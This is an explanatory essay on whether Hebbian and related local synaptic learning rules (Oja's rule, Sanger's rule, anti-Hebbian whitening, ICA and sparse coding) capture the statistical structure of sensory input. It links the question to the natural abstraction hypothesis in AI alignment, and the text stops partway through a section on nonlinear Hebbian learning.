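# Do the brain's learning rules recover the statistical structure of the environment?

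## The question and the argument behind it

Synaptic plasticity is the lasting change in the strength of connections between nerve cells, and neuroscientists generally regard it as the physical basis of learning and memory. Each connection, or synapse, changes according to local signals, chiefly the activity of the two cells it joins. In simple mathematical models, such changes leave a neuron with connection strengths that reflect correlations among its inputs, meaning which inputs tend to be active together. These models do not settle whether real brains learn the structure of the sensory world this way, how much of that structure correlations could capture, or how much of a brain's wiring was there before any experience.

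These neuroscience questions also matter for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Some alignment researchers hope that any capable learner in our world will arrive at much the same concepts as humans. That hope looks more reasonable if the brain gets its concepts by applying a simple statistical procedure to its surroundings, since another learner could apply a similar procedure to the same surroundings.

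### Neurons, synapses and local rules

A neuron receives signals from other neurons. When its combined input is strong enough, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down its axon, the fibre that leads to other cells. Its firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. The strength of a synapse, which modellers call its weight, determines how strongly a spike in the sending cell pushes the receiving cell towards firing, or away from it if the synapse is inhibitory.

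Most of the theory uses a very simple model neuron whose output y is a weighted sum of its inputs: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If two inputs fire at 10 and 20 spikes per second and have weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the output is 5 + 4 = 9 spikes per second. Learning in this model means changing the weights.

Real synapses change on several timescales. Some become stronger or weaker for a few seconds and then drift back. Others keep their new strength for hours after suitable stimulation. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* (2014) links these longer changes, called long-term potentiation (strengthening) and long-term depression (weakening), to lasting memory.

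In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing another, it becomes more efficient at firing that cell. Gerstner, in *Models of synaptic Plasticity*, points out that the rule is local and that it depends on the two cells being active at the same time. The simplest formula for the change in synaptic strength is Δw = ηxy, where x is the activity of the sending cell, y is that of the receiving cell, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. A rule of this type is called Hebbian. An anti-Hebbian rule has the opposite sign, so joint activity weakens the synapse.

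A local learning rule changes a synapse using only signals available at that synapse. These include the activity of the two cells it connects, but a rule can also use a chemical that spreads through the tissue after a reward and still be local, because the chemical reaches the synapse. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains most artificial neural networks, is not local. It adjusts the weight of each connection according to that weight's contribution to an error at the network's output, and calculating this contribution requires the weights of other connections further along the path to the output.

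Much of the evidence about learning from sensory input comes from vision, where the route into the brain is well mapped. Each photoreceptor in the retina responds to the light level in a small region of the scene. The retina's output cells, the ganglion cells, send their axons to several destinations. Oxford University Press' *Neuroscience 6e Chapter 12 Summary* lists destinations that control the pupil's reflex to light, regulate the body's daily rhythm, and direct eye and head movements. The route for seeing runs through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex, or V1.

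The pathway preserves a map of the scene. CUNY's *Visual Pathways* describes how neighbouring neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus receive information about neighbouring parts of the visual field, while input from the two eyes stays in separate layers, three for each eye. Signals from the left half of the visual field reach the right half of the brain, and signals from the right half reach the left, whichever eye they come from (Michigan State University's *Visual System*). A sensory neuron's receptive field is the pattern of stimulation to which it responds, and neurons in the nucleus have small, round receptive fields. Further up the hierarchy, neurons respond best to more complicated stimuli, and some cortical areas respond selectively to objects such as faces (Neurotorium's *Visual processing hierarchy*). Learning by local rules is one possible explanation for how neurons along this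 pathway acquire their receptive fields.

### What counts as statistical structure

Two quantities covary if they tend to rise and fall together. For example, we could record the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, A and B, in four photographs.

| Photograph | A | B | A minus its mean | B minus its mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
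| 3 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Both pixels have a mean of 5. The covariance of A and B is the average of the last column, which is 3. It is positive because the pixels are dim together in the first two photographs and bright together in the other two. The same calculation with a pixel paired with itself gives its variance, here 5 for each. Arranged in a grid, the four numbers make the covariance matrix:

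C = [5 3; 3 5]

with the variances on the diagonal and the covariance in the other two places. For a thousand pixels the matrix has a thousand rows and a thousand columns, one entry for every pair.

The matrix also shows the directions in which the input varies most. When both pixels brighten by the same amount, the input moves along the direction (1, 1). Multiplying (1, 1) by C gives (8, 8), which points the same way and is eight times as long. A direction that C only stretches is an eigenvector, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue. The other eigenvector, (1, −1), describes one pixel brightening while the other darkens, and its eigenvalue is only 2. These eigenvectors are the principal components of the data, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. Replacing the two pixel values with one number, their joint brightness, therefore keeps 8 of the 10 units of variance.

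There is reason to expect Hebbian learning to pick up the statistical structure of its inputs. The rule multiplies an input by the output, and the output is a weighted sum of inputs, so the result contains products of pairs of inputs. If activity is measured from its mean, these pairwise products average to the entries of the inputs' covariance matrix.

However, "the statistical structure of the environment" can mean more than pairwise correlation. The statistics in the covariance matrix are called second-order statistics, and a learner could capture all of them and still miss a good deal of other structure.

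Higher-order structure consists of regularities that the covariance matrix does not show. For example, suppose that two pixels are each light half the time and dark otherwise, independently of each other, and that a third is light exactly when the first two differ. Any two of the pixels determine the third, but every pair is uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is the same as if all three were independent.

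The environment also has regularities across time. Shuffling the frames of a film leaves the covariances among pixels within a frame unchanged, but it destroys smooth movement and the evidence that a ball in one frame is the same ball in the next. A learning rule could use this evidence only if it compared activity at successive moments.

The last sense of "statistical structure" is the hidden causes of the input. Perhaps pixels A and B brighten together because a cloud has moved off the sun. The amount of sunlight is then a latent variable, which the observer does not measure directly but which explains why the measured quantities vary together. If the remaining variation in each pixel is unrelated noise, someone who already knows how much sunlight there is learns nothing more about B by looking at A. But a white cat walking in and out of view across both pixels could produce the same covariance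 matrix, so the matrix alone is not enough to identify the cause. This sense matters most for how alignment researchers want to use the theory, because everyday concepts like "cat" and "tree" are among these causes.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out the hope about shared concepts as a three-part hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021).

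Abstractability is the claim that the physical world permits low-dimensional summaries. For most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth argues that this should be common because of chaos. If balls bounce in a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions and velocities grow until nobody can say where any ball is, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. A distant observer can use only those few numbers, which are the quantities that the ideal gas law relies on.

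Human-compatibility is the claim that such summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use in thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of other learners will come to use approximately the same summaries. McDougall (2021), in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, keeps the same three-part division and uses "natural" to refer to convergence. In this sense, a natural abstraction is a low-dimensional summary of part of the world that many different kinds of learner are expected to use. Wentworth and others have since worked on a formal counterpart, the natural latent. The parts of a system are independent given its natural latent, and an observer can still infer the latent when a part is missing.

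Wentworth regarded the first two claims as empirical and convergence as closer to mathematics, ideally to be established by theorems. To test abstractability, he proposed simulating a realistic system in detail and checking whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional. The test of human-compatibility was whether people would recognise the resulting summaries. To test convergence, he suggested training a learner in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then looking for them inside the learner. His long-term goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could take any environment and output its abstractions in a standard form. He wrote in 2021 that the tools for testing the hypothesis did not yet exist.

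The question matters to alignment researchers because people value things like trees, cars and other people, none of which appears as such in a particle-level description of the world. Anyone who wants an AI system to protect trees has to connect the human concept of a tree to something in the system's world model. If humans and the system share the concept, the connection may be fairly easy to find. *Convergence of abstractions* describes the sort of plan this would permit, in which developers build a system whose world model represents human values accurately enough, then build a simpler optimiser around it that takes that representation as its target. The same text calls this plan far from sufficient for safe superintelligence. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the research agenda, describes a related use, reading a system's concepts to inspect it for unsafe properties.

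Learners could converge on the same concepts even if the world alone does not fix those concepts. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that learners often converge but compares this to the way sharks and dolphins, with very different ancestors, came to have similar bodies. Both needed to swim fast, and both had a spine. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no spine and look nothing like either. On this view, two learners may share a concept because they faced similar pressures and started from similar designs, and they could stop agreeing when the design or the pressure changes. This matters a lot for alignment. An AI system's concept of goodness might match the human one in almost every ordinary case and still diverge under powerful optimisation. A concept that the world itself fixes for any learner should be less likely to diverge.

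### From synapses to abstractions

In late 2022 Samuel Nellessen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner tried to use biology to support the hypothesis in a sequence of posts on LessWrong, a web forum where much alignment research appears. A few months earlier, Kirchner had written *The brain that builds itself* (2022), about how developing brains use their own activity to help wire themselves. The sequence aimed to show why natural abstractions should emerge in biological brains, to give evidence and a mechanism for this, and to draw out the implications.

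Nellessen and Kirchner (2022) started from the observation that nobody knows how to define "tree" formally enough to convey the concept to an alien mind, yet people easily talk to one another about trees. In *Hebbian Natural Abstractions*, the sequence's mathematical post, they concluded that this must have something to do with how the brain learns. They modeled this learning with a Hebbian rule that includes a decay term, and derived that a neuron with many inputs extracts a principal component of them and that the connections within a layer come to mirror the covariance matrix. They presented this as standard computational neuroscience and a first-order approximation, and acknowledged that their picture of a sensory hierarchy leaves out feedback connections and the mixing of the senses.

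Nellessen ends the mathematical post by promising another on the evidence from neuroscience. That post seems never to have appeared, which would leave the biological part of the case unwritten apart from some passing citations. Nellessen's list of posts in September 2025 had only the introduction, from November 2022, and the mathematical post, from that December. LessWrong's list under the tag *Natural Abstraction* had the same two in February 2026.

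Nellessen and Kirchner did not number the steps of their reasoning. Written out, the argument that leads from synapses to shared concepts has five premises:

1. A local, correlation-driven learning rule settles on weights that the statistics of its input determine. This is a claim about models, and mathematics can settle it for any particular rule.

2. Synapses in the cortex follow such rules. Here the evidence has to come from recordings of real synapses as they strengthen and weaken, preferably in living animals and under natural patterns of activity.

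3. Through these rules, experience makes the brain's circuits match the environment. Experience has to be instructive for this to hold, meaning that it determines what a circuit becomes selective for. If it is merely permissive, it allows or maintains a selectivity that has other causes, such as genes or the spontaneous activity that neurons produce without any stimulus.

4. What the circuits capture includes the natural abstractions. A principal component is a low-dimensional summary, but so are many other things, and the premise requires the summaries that brains learn to be the ones that carry information about distant parts of the world and correspond to human concepts.

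5. Other learners in the same world will therefore share those abstractions. The "other learners" of most interest are artificial networks, whose design, training data and learning procedure all differ from the brain's.

The last claim could be true even if the argument for it from synapses fails. Researchers already compare artificial networks with one another without mentioning Hebb, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that in a few studies more powerful models had more similar internal representations than weaker ones. A 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which successful models are all alike, as happy families are in Tolstoy's line. These networks generally learn by backpropagation, so agreement among them would support premise 5 but wouldn't show how synapses in the cortex change.

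## What a Hebbian neuron learns from correlated inputs

Premise 1 of the argument is that a local, correlation-driven rule settles on weights determined by the statistics of its input. Whether this is true depends a good deal on the rule. Nellessen and Kirchner defended the premise for Hebbian learning with a constant rate of decay, but it generally fails for that rule. A small change to the decay term makes the premise true, at least for a single neuron.

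### Growth without limit

Take the linear neuron again, write its weighted sum as y = w·x, and measure every input from its mean. The pairwise products in the plain Hebbian rule then average to entries of the covariance matrix C, so the average change in the weights is Cw. If learning is slow, the weights follow

dw/dt = Cw

with time in units that absorb the learning rate.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each with variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The covariance matrix is then C = [2 1; 1 2]. Its first principal component is (1, 1), with an eigenvalue of 3, and its second is (1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 1. The part of the weight vector along (1, 1) grows as e³ᵗ, and the part along (1, −1) grows as eᵗ. A neuron with initial weights (1, 0) starts with equal amounts of both. At t = 1 its weights are about (11.4, 8.7), and at t = 2 they are about (205, 198).

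The two weights become nearly equal, as they are in the first principal component, so the neuron picks up the main correlation in its input. But the weights never stop growing. Lecture slides from MIT give a short proof that this happens for any input. Under the plain Hebbian rule, the squared length of the weight vector changes at a rate proportional to y², which is positive whenever the neuron responds.

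### Why constant decay does not fix it

Nellessen and Kirchner's remedy is to let every weight decay at a constant rate ρ, in proportion to its size. The averaged rule becomes

dw/dt = Cw − ρw = (C − ρI)w

where I is the identity matrix. They then look for the weights at which learning comes to rest. Setting the average change to zero gives Cw = ρw, which is the eigenvector equation, and they conclude that w must be an eigenvector of C.

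This algebra is correct as far as it goes, but it assumes that a resting state exists. For a given ρ, the equation Cw = ρw has a solution other than w = 0 only if ρ happens to equal one of the eigenvalues of C. The decay rate belongs to the synapse, while the eigenvalues belong to the input, and nothing in the rule brings them together. With the same two inputs as before, each part of the weight vector grows at a rate equal to its eigenvalue minus ρ:

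| ρ | Growth rate along (1, 1) | Growth rate along (1, −1) | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | They grow without limit |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | They grow without limit along (1, 1) |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | They come to rest along (1, 1) |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | They shrink to zero |

Only ρ = 3 gives the result the sequence requires. Even then, the final length of the weight vector depends on the initial weights, and a 1% rise in the variances and covariances of the input would make the weights grow again. Nellessen and Kirchner describe the rule as stable and illustrate this with a simulation. A simulation with strong decay would show no runaway growth, but its weights would be shrinking toward zero.

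The weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the first principal component. In every row of the table, the part along (1, 1) grows relative to the other part by a factor of e²ᵗ. Putting a ceiling on each weight stops the growth but can change the direction. With C = [2 1; 1 2], both weights end up at the ceiling, so they are equal and the direction is still correct. But if C = [5 2; 2 2], the first principal component is (2, 1), and both weights still climb to the ceiling under the plain Hebbian rule, so their ratio is 1:1 instead of 2:1.

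### Oja's rule

Nellessen and Kirchner add that other rules lead to equivalent results, and the best known of these does what they want. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, started from a blunt way to stop runaway growth: after each Hebbian step, divide all the weights by the length of the weight vector, so that the length stays at 1. He then showed that for small steps this division is almost the same as subtracting a decay term that depends on the neuron's output:

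Δw = ηy(x − yw)

The first part, ηyx, is the ordinary Hebbian change. The second part, −ηy²w, shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, as before, but now the rate of decay goes up with the square of the output. Averaging over the inputs gives

dw/dt = Cw − (w·Cw)w

where w·Cw is the variance of the output. At rest, Cw = (w·Cw)w. This is the eigenvector equation once more, but the decay rate is no longer a constant that someone has to choose. If w is an eigenvector of length 1, then w·Cw is exactly its eigenvalue, so the equation holds. Weights that are too long produce a large output and decay faster, and weights that are too short decay more slowly than they grow.

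Every eigenvector of length 1 is a resting state, but only the first principal component is a stable one. If the neuron's weights lie along (1, −1), the output variance and the decay rate are both 1. Any small disturbance along (1, 1) then grows at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2 until the weights align with it. If the weights lie along (1, 1) instead, the decay rate is 3, and a disturbance along (1, −1) shrinks at a rate of 2. With this decay, a neuron that starts at (1, 0) has weights of about (0.80, 0.61) at t = 1 and (0.72, 0.69) at t = 2, and approaches (0.71, 0.71).

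Oja proved that the averaged rule always ends at the first principal component or its negative, provided that one eigenvalue is larger than all the others and the starting weights are not exactly at right angles to the component. The rule is also local, because the change in a synapse's strength depends only on its input, its current weight and the response of its neuron. Oja suggested that a real neuron might achieve something similar because its synapses compete for a limited supply of receptor molecules, membrane or energy.

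He also gave an example of how such a neuron could be useful. The input is one fixed pattern, with independent noise of equal strength added to every input each time. The first eigenvector of the input's correlation matrix is then the pattern itself, so the neuron's weights become a copy of the pattern and the neuron can detect it, even if no individual input shows it clearly.

In that example the pattern is the average input. The average affects learning when a neuron doesn't measure its inputs from their means, because the matrix that drives learning then contains the products of the means as well as the covariances. An input that fires steadily at a high rate could then gain a large weight even though it carries no information. The result about principal components of the covariance matrix therefore requires a neuron that somehow discounts average activity.

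The averaged equation also holds only if learning is slow compared with changes in the input. Otherwise, the weights reflect whatever arrived last. Chrol-Cannon and Jin (2015), in *Learning structure of sensory inputs with synaptic plasticity leads to interference*, measured this in simulated networks of spiking neurons with recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network. They applied three learning rules based on biological data to three tasks: recognising speakers from a vowel, recognising human movements on video, and telling apart artificial signals. Each kind of input changed the synapses in its own characteristic way, so the rules were sensitive to structure in the input. But later inputs overwrote 80% to 96% of these changes in eight of the nine combinations of rule and task, and 58% in the ninth. On the video task, all three rules made recognition worse than it was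 with the random starting weights. These rules are more complicated than Oja's, and the result doesn't contradict his theorem, but it does show how much the theorem depends on the assumption that learning is slow.

### More than one neuron

One neuron that follows Oja's rule summarises its input in a single number. A layer of such neurons does no better if each learns on its own, because they all learn the same component. To learn different components, the neurons have to influence one another.

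Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, put the neurons in a fixed order. The first follows Oja's rule. The second applies the same rule to what remains of the input after subtracting the first neuron's contribution (its output times its weights). The third learns from what remains after subtracting the contributions of the first two, and so on. With C = [2 1; 1 2], the first neuron learns the direction (1, 1), and subtracting its contribution leaves the second with only the variation along (1, −1). Sanger proved that random starting weights converge on the principal components, in decreasing order of variance, if the learning rate falls gradually towards zero. In practice, errors in the first few neurons grow as they carry over to later ones, which makes the later components inaccurate.

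Sanger also tried the rule on photographs. He trained a network with 64 inputs and 8 outputs on two passes through one photograph, cut into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The eight outputs took 23 bits per block to store, compared with 512 for the original pixels, and the picture rebuilt from them had an error equal to 4.3% of the original's variance. He then used the same weights to code a photograph of a dog that he hadn't used in training. The error was 2.3%, although he allowed more bits per block. He attributed this result to the similar statistics of the two images. It is encouraging for premise 1, because the weights captured something true of both photographs and hadn't merely stored the first.

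It is less clear whether a brain could use Sanger's rule. Sanger described a version that he considered local, in which each output neuron inhibits the input units in proportion to its activity, so that the next neuron receives a weakened input. This works only if each inhibitory connection always has the same strength as its matching forward connection. Pehlevan, Hu and Chklovskii (2015), in *A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Neural Network for Linear Subspace Learning*, classify the rule as nonlocal because the change at one neuron's synapses depends on the weights and activities of other neurons. The disagreement is about how much circuitry to assume. Each synapse can get the signals it needs if the pairs of connections are perfectly matched and the neurons have a fixed order, but both are strong requirements.

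The subspace network in *Neural networks, principal components, and subspaces* (Oja, 1989) does not put its neurons in a fixed order. Every neuron learns from what remains of the input after the contributions of all the neurons, including its own, are subtracted. *Principal Components, Minor Components, and Linear Neural Networks* (Oja, 1992) explains that this network finds the right subspace but usually not the components themselves. For example, a network with two neurons finds the plane that contains the first two principal components, but the neurons' weight vectors can be any pair of perpendicular directions in that plane.

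In the extreme case of two neurons and two inputs, the plane is the whole input space. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length 1, are a resting state of the subspace network, but so are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the second pair, each neuron relays one input, so neither neuron alone reveals that the inputs are correlated. With a thousand inputs and two neurons, the statistics determine the plane, but the directions within it depend on the starting weights and on chance.

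Oja describes getting around this by giving each neuron a different constant that scales how much it subtracts. The neurons then settle on the true components. The statistics of the input again determine the result, but only because the neurons differed from the start.

Pehlevan and colleagues also reached the subspace, but with a network whose output neurons are connected to each other. They started from the goal that similar inputs should produce similar outputs, even though there are far fewer outputs than inputs. The human retina needs this sort of compression, since by the figures they cite it has 125 million photoreceptors and only about 1 million ganglion cells to carry their signals onward. In the network they derived from this goal, the connections from the inputs follow a Hebbian rule and those between the outputs follow an anti-Hebbian one. Each change depends only on the activity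 of the two neurons involved and the synapse's own state. If the network settles, its neurons span the subspace of the top principal components, and no other subspace is stable. But rotating all the outputs together leaves their similarities unchanged, so this network can't single out the individual components either.

Convergence isn't guaranteed in every such design. Leen studied networks of this kind with recurrent connections and found that, for some parameter values, the principal-component solution exists alongside other resting states or endless cycles. The network's final state then depends on its history as well as the statistics of its input. For the symmetric subspace rule, Karhunen (1994), in *Stability of Oja's PCA Subspace Rule*, derived the conditions on the learning rate under which the weights stay bounded.

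A network can learn the subspace without a Hebbian rule. Sanger compared his network with one that learns by backpropagation to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer. If such a network is linear, its middle layer also ends up spanning the first few principal components, in a mixture that depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Two networks with different learning rules can therefore find the same subspace even if no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other.

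### Connections within a layer

The second result in Nellessen and Kirchner's sequence is about neurons in the same layer that connect to one another. Here they apply Hebbian learning with constant decay to the connection between neurons i and j:

dwᵢⱼ/dt = xᵢxⱼ − ρwᵢⱼ

On average, the first term is the covariance of the two neurons' activity, so the weight settles at wᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ/ρ. For the whole layer, W = C/ρ, so the weight matrix is a scaled copy of the covariance matrix.

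Constant decay stabilizes the weights in this derivation because the growth term doesn't contain the weight. Whatever the value of ρ, a weight above Cᵢⱼ/ρ shrinks and a weight below it grows. The growth term lacks the weight only because Nellessen and Kirchner explicitly assume that input from earlier layers dominates the activity and that the recurrent connections don't noticeably affect it. They support this with evidence that sensory stimulation dominates neural activity. Yet they also conclude that the learned connections will amplify signals that are present in many inputs and suppress those that are not. Connections that amplify a signal do affect activity, which in turn affects learning.

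To see what difference this makes, consider a single mode, a pattern of activity across the layer that the recurrent connections feed back to itself with strength w. In the two-input example, (1, 1) is one mode and (1, −1) is another. If the input drives the mode with strength h, its activity r settles where r = h + wr, which gives r = h/(1 − w). A feedback strength of 0.5 doubles the activity. If the input to the mode has variance c, its activity has variance c/(1 − w)², and the learning rule becomes

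dw/dt = c/(1 − w)² − ρw

The weight is at rest when w(1 − w)² = c/ρ. If c/ρ = 0.1, the sequence's formula gives w = 0.1, but the true resting value is about 0.13 because stronger feedback increases the activity, which strengthens the feedback further. A second resting value, near 0.59, is unstable, and a weight that starts above it keeps growing.

For w between 0 and 1, w(1 − w)² has a maximum of 4/27, or about 0.148, at w = 1/3. If c/ρ is larger than that, no resting state exists. The feedback strengthens until w approaches 1 and activity in the linear model grows without bound. The formula W = C/ρ does not show this, because it gives a finite weight for any variance and any positive decay rate.

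For C = [2 1; 1 2], whose larger eigenvalue is 3, the decay rate must be more than 20.25 for the layer to settle. With ρ = 30, and with each neuron connected to itself as well as to the other, as W = C/ρ implies, the feedback strength is about 0.133 for (1, 1) and 0.036 for (1, −1). These strengths are in the ratio 3.7 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for the eigenvalues, so the wiring still reflects the input's statistics but exaggerates the strongest correlations. As long as decay is strong and the connections are weak, the exaggeration is slight and the sequence's result is a reasonable approximation.

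Models with more realistic inputs add further controls on learning. *Hebbian Learning of the Statistical and Geometrical Structure of Visual Input* (Bednar, 2014) reviews a family of simulations of V1 in which connections to and between neurons start unspecific and change by a Hebbian rule. The simulations normalise each neuron's weights, and each neuron adjusts its excitability to keep its average activity constant. When given natural images, the model neurons develop receptive fields and connections with their neighbours that resemble those in animals. The modeller fixes the pathway from the eye in advance and sets a number of parameters by hand, so these simulations show that Hebbian learning can produce such receptive fields and connections when other mechanisms constrain it.

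### Learning a correlation in order to remove it

When an anti-Hebbian rule acts on an inhibitory connection, joint activity strengthens the inhibition. Suppose two neurons each receive one of the two correlated inputs and inhibit each other with strength m. When both inputs are high, each neuron dampens the other, so variation along (1, 1) shrinks by a factor of 1 + m. When one input is high and the other low, the inhibition increases the difference between the neurons, so variation along (1, −1) grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m).

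The inhibition strengthens as long as the neurons' outputs remain positively correlated. It stops at m ≈ 0.27, where the two outputs are uncorrelated. No decay term is needed to make it stop, because the correlation that drives the learning has gone. Hebbian connections respond to the same inputs quite differently:

| | Variance along (1, 1) | Variance along (1, −1) | Correlation between the two neurons |
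|---|---|---|---|
| Input alone | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| With Hebbian connections, ρ = 30 | 3.99 | 1.08 | 0.58 |
| With anti-Hebbian inhibition | 1.87 | 1.87 | 0 |

The covariance matrix of the input determines the connections in both Hebbian and anti-Hebbian layers, so measuring the connections would let a researcher infer something about the correlations in the input. But the Hebbian layer strengthens those correlations in the activity it passes on, while the anti-Hebbian layer removes them.

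Földiák (1990), in *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning*, combined Hebbian and anti-Hebbian learning in one model. Each neuron learns its input connections by a Hebbian rule, which draws it towards recurring patterns. Each neuron also inhibits all the others through connections that learn by an anti-Hebbian rule, and this inhibition discourages several neurons from responding to the same pattern. Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) list many later networks built on these two ideas, at first with neurons that have only a firing rate and then with spiking neurons.

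The physiologist Horace Barlow offered a reason why removing correlations could be part of learning about the world. He thought that much of what the senses send to the brain is redundant, in that one part of the message predicts another, and that a good sensory code should reduce this redundancy. Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, argued that the redundancy is also the source of the brain's knowledge of its surroundings. Some of that knowledge can come from the means, variances and covariances of sensory messages. A brain that has stored it has a model of what usually happens, and can notice unexpected events at once by comparing incoming messages with the model. Barlow also thought that independent signals would make later learning easier, since the brain could then form associations with combinations of them.

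This idea, now known as efficient coding, has been applied most clearly to the retina. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so the signals of neighbouring photoreceptors are highly correlated. Many ganglion cells respond to the difference between the light at the centre of their receptive field and the light around it. Subtracting the surround removes much of what the cell's neighbours already signal. Engineers say that a code whitens the signal if it removes all the correlations and gives every direction of variation the same variance, as the anti-Hebbian pair in the table does.

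Whitening an image completely would amplify noise from the photoreceptors. A circuit whitens a signal by amplifying its weakest variations, which in images are the finest details, and at that scale the noise can be as large as the signal. Efficient coding therefore predicts that the retina whitens coarse variations and smooths over fine ones, with more smoothing in dim light. A retina that does this matches the statistics of natural scenes, but the match may come from natural selection rather than from learning by the animal. Bednar's models, for instance, build in the centre-surround cells from the start.

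Whitening also changes what a Hebbian neuron further along the pathway can learn. In a fully whitened signal, every direction has the same variance, so Oja's theorem no longer applies, because it requires one eigenvalue to be larger than the rest. The averaged rule still brings the weight vector to length 1 but does not change its direction. Real retinas presumably don't whiten fully, so some correlations should still reach the cortex. But the more correlations the early stages remove, the more of the remaining structure lies outside the covariance matrix, where a linear neuron with Oja's rule cannot find it.

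## Structure that pairwise correlations leave out

A signal with no pairwise correlations can still have plenty of structure. Whitening a photograph removes the correlations between its pixels, but the edges survive and people can usually still recognise the scene. The remaining structure is higher-order, and two small examples show why a covariance matrix cannot represent it.

### What the covariance matrix cannot record

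In the earlier example of three pixels, the third is light exactly when the first two differ. With +1 for dark and −1 for light, x₃ = x₁x₂. Only four patterns can occur, all equally often: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each pixel averages zero. The product of any two pixels equals the third (for example, x₁x₃ = x₁²x₂ = x₂), so it averages zero as well. The covariance matrix is therefore the identity matrix.

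The regularity appears only in the product of all three inputs, which is always 1 here but would average 0 if the inputs were independent. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are instead independent and a fourth input equals x₁x₂x₃, products of two or even three different inputs average 0, and only the product of all four has a different average than it would if all the inputs were independent.

The other example concerns hidden causes. Suppose two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, are each 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise +2 or −2 with equal probability. Each has a variance of 1. Two detectors pick up the mixtures (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2, which are the sources rotated by 45°. The mixtures also have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0, as they would after a rotation by any other angle. A learner that uses only second-order statistics therefore cannot tell which axes correspond to the sources.

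Fourth powers do distinguish them. The average of s⁴ is 4 for each source but 3.5 for each mixture, and a Gaussian (bell-curve) variable with the same variance would give 3. Subtracting 3 gives the excess kurtosis, which here is 1 for the sources and 0.5 for the mixtures. Positive values are typical of sparse signals, which are near zero most of the time and occasionally large. Mixing independent signals makes the result more Gaussian, so a learner can recover the sources by looking for the directions in which its input is least Gaussian. This fails if both sources are Gaussian, because their mixtures then have the same distribution at every angle and no method can find the original axes.

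### Waves and edges in photographs

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, compared principal component analysis with independent component analysis (ICA) on 100,000 patches of photographs, each 64 by 64 pixels. The leading principal components were waves extending across the whole patch. ICA, which searches for the least Gaussian directions in a whitened input, gave short, localised stripes, each with its own position and orientation.

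The waves arise because the covariance of two pixels in a photograph depends mainly on how far apart they are, and hardly at all on where they lie in the patch. In a long row of pixels, the covariance at distance d can be written as c(d). Multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave cos(kx) gives, at pixel x, the sum of c(d)cos(k(x + d)) over all distances to the left and right. Since c(d) is the same in both directions, the sine terms cancel and the sum equals cos(kx) times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. Random noise with the same c(d) would have the same principal components, although it contains no edges or objects.

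Real neurons in V1 look more like the output of ICA. Many of them, called simple cells, respond best to an edge or bar with a particular orientation in a small part of the visual field. Researchers often model their receptive fields as Gabor filters, which are waves that fade out a short distance from their centre.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained filters of this kind in 1996 with a method called sparse coding. Their model represents an image patch x as a sum of features, each multiplied by the activity of one model neuron. It chooses the features and activities to minimise

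E = ½|x − Wy|² + λS(y)

where the columns of W are the features, y is the list of activities, and S(y) is a penalty that grows when many neurons are active. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of the patch and the second rewards using few neurons. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained similar filters from natural images with ICA. The result isn't peculiar to these two methods. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* reports fairly similar filters from another kind of network, trained on 40,000 whitened patches.

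Artificial networks trained by backpropagation to label photographs also develop Gabor-like filters in their first layer. Ricci and colleagues followed three such networks through training and found that the excess kurtosis of the first layer's responses rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. They also tracked the filters of one network, AlexNet, and its Gabor filters formed at the same time.

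The match with V1 is imperfect. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* notes that Dario Ringach found important differences between the receptive fields of simple cells in macaques and the components that ICA learns. It is unclear how much these filters improve a description of natural images. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) points out that some earlier studies found that higher-order correlations in natural images were insignificant, while others reported that ICA removed more than twice as much redundancy as second-order methods. So the covariance matrix leaves out the structure that produces V1-like filters, but this structure may be a small share of the redundancy in an image.

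### Nonlinear Hebbian learning

Neither sparse coding nor ICA sounds much like something a synapse could do. But Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, showed that both come down to a small change in the Hebbian rule:

Δw = ηx f(w·x)

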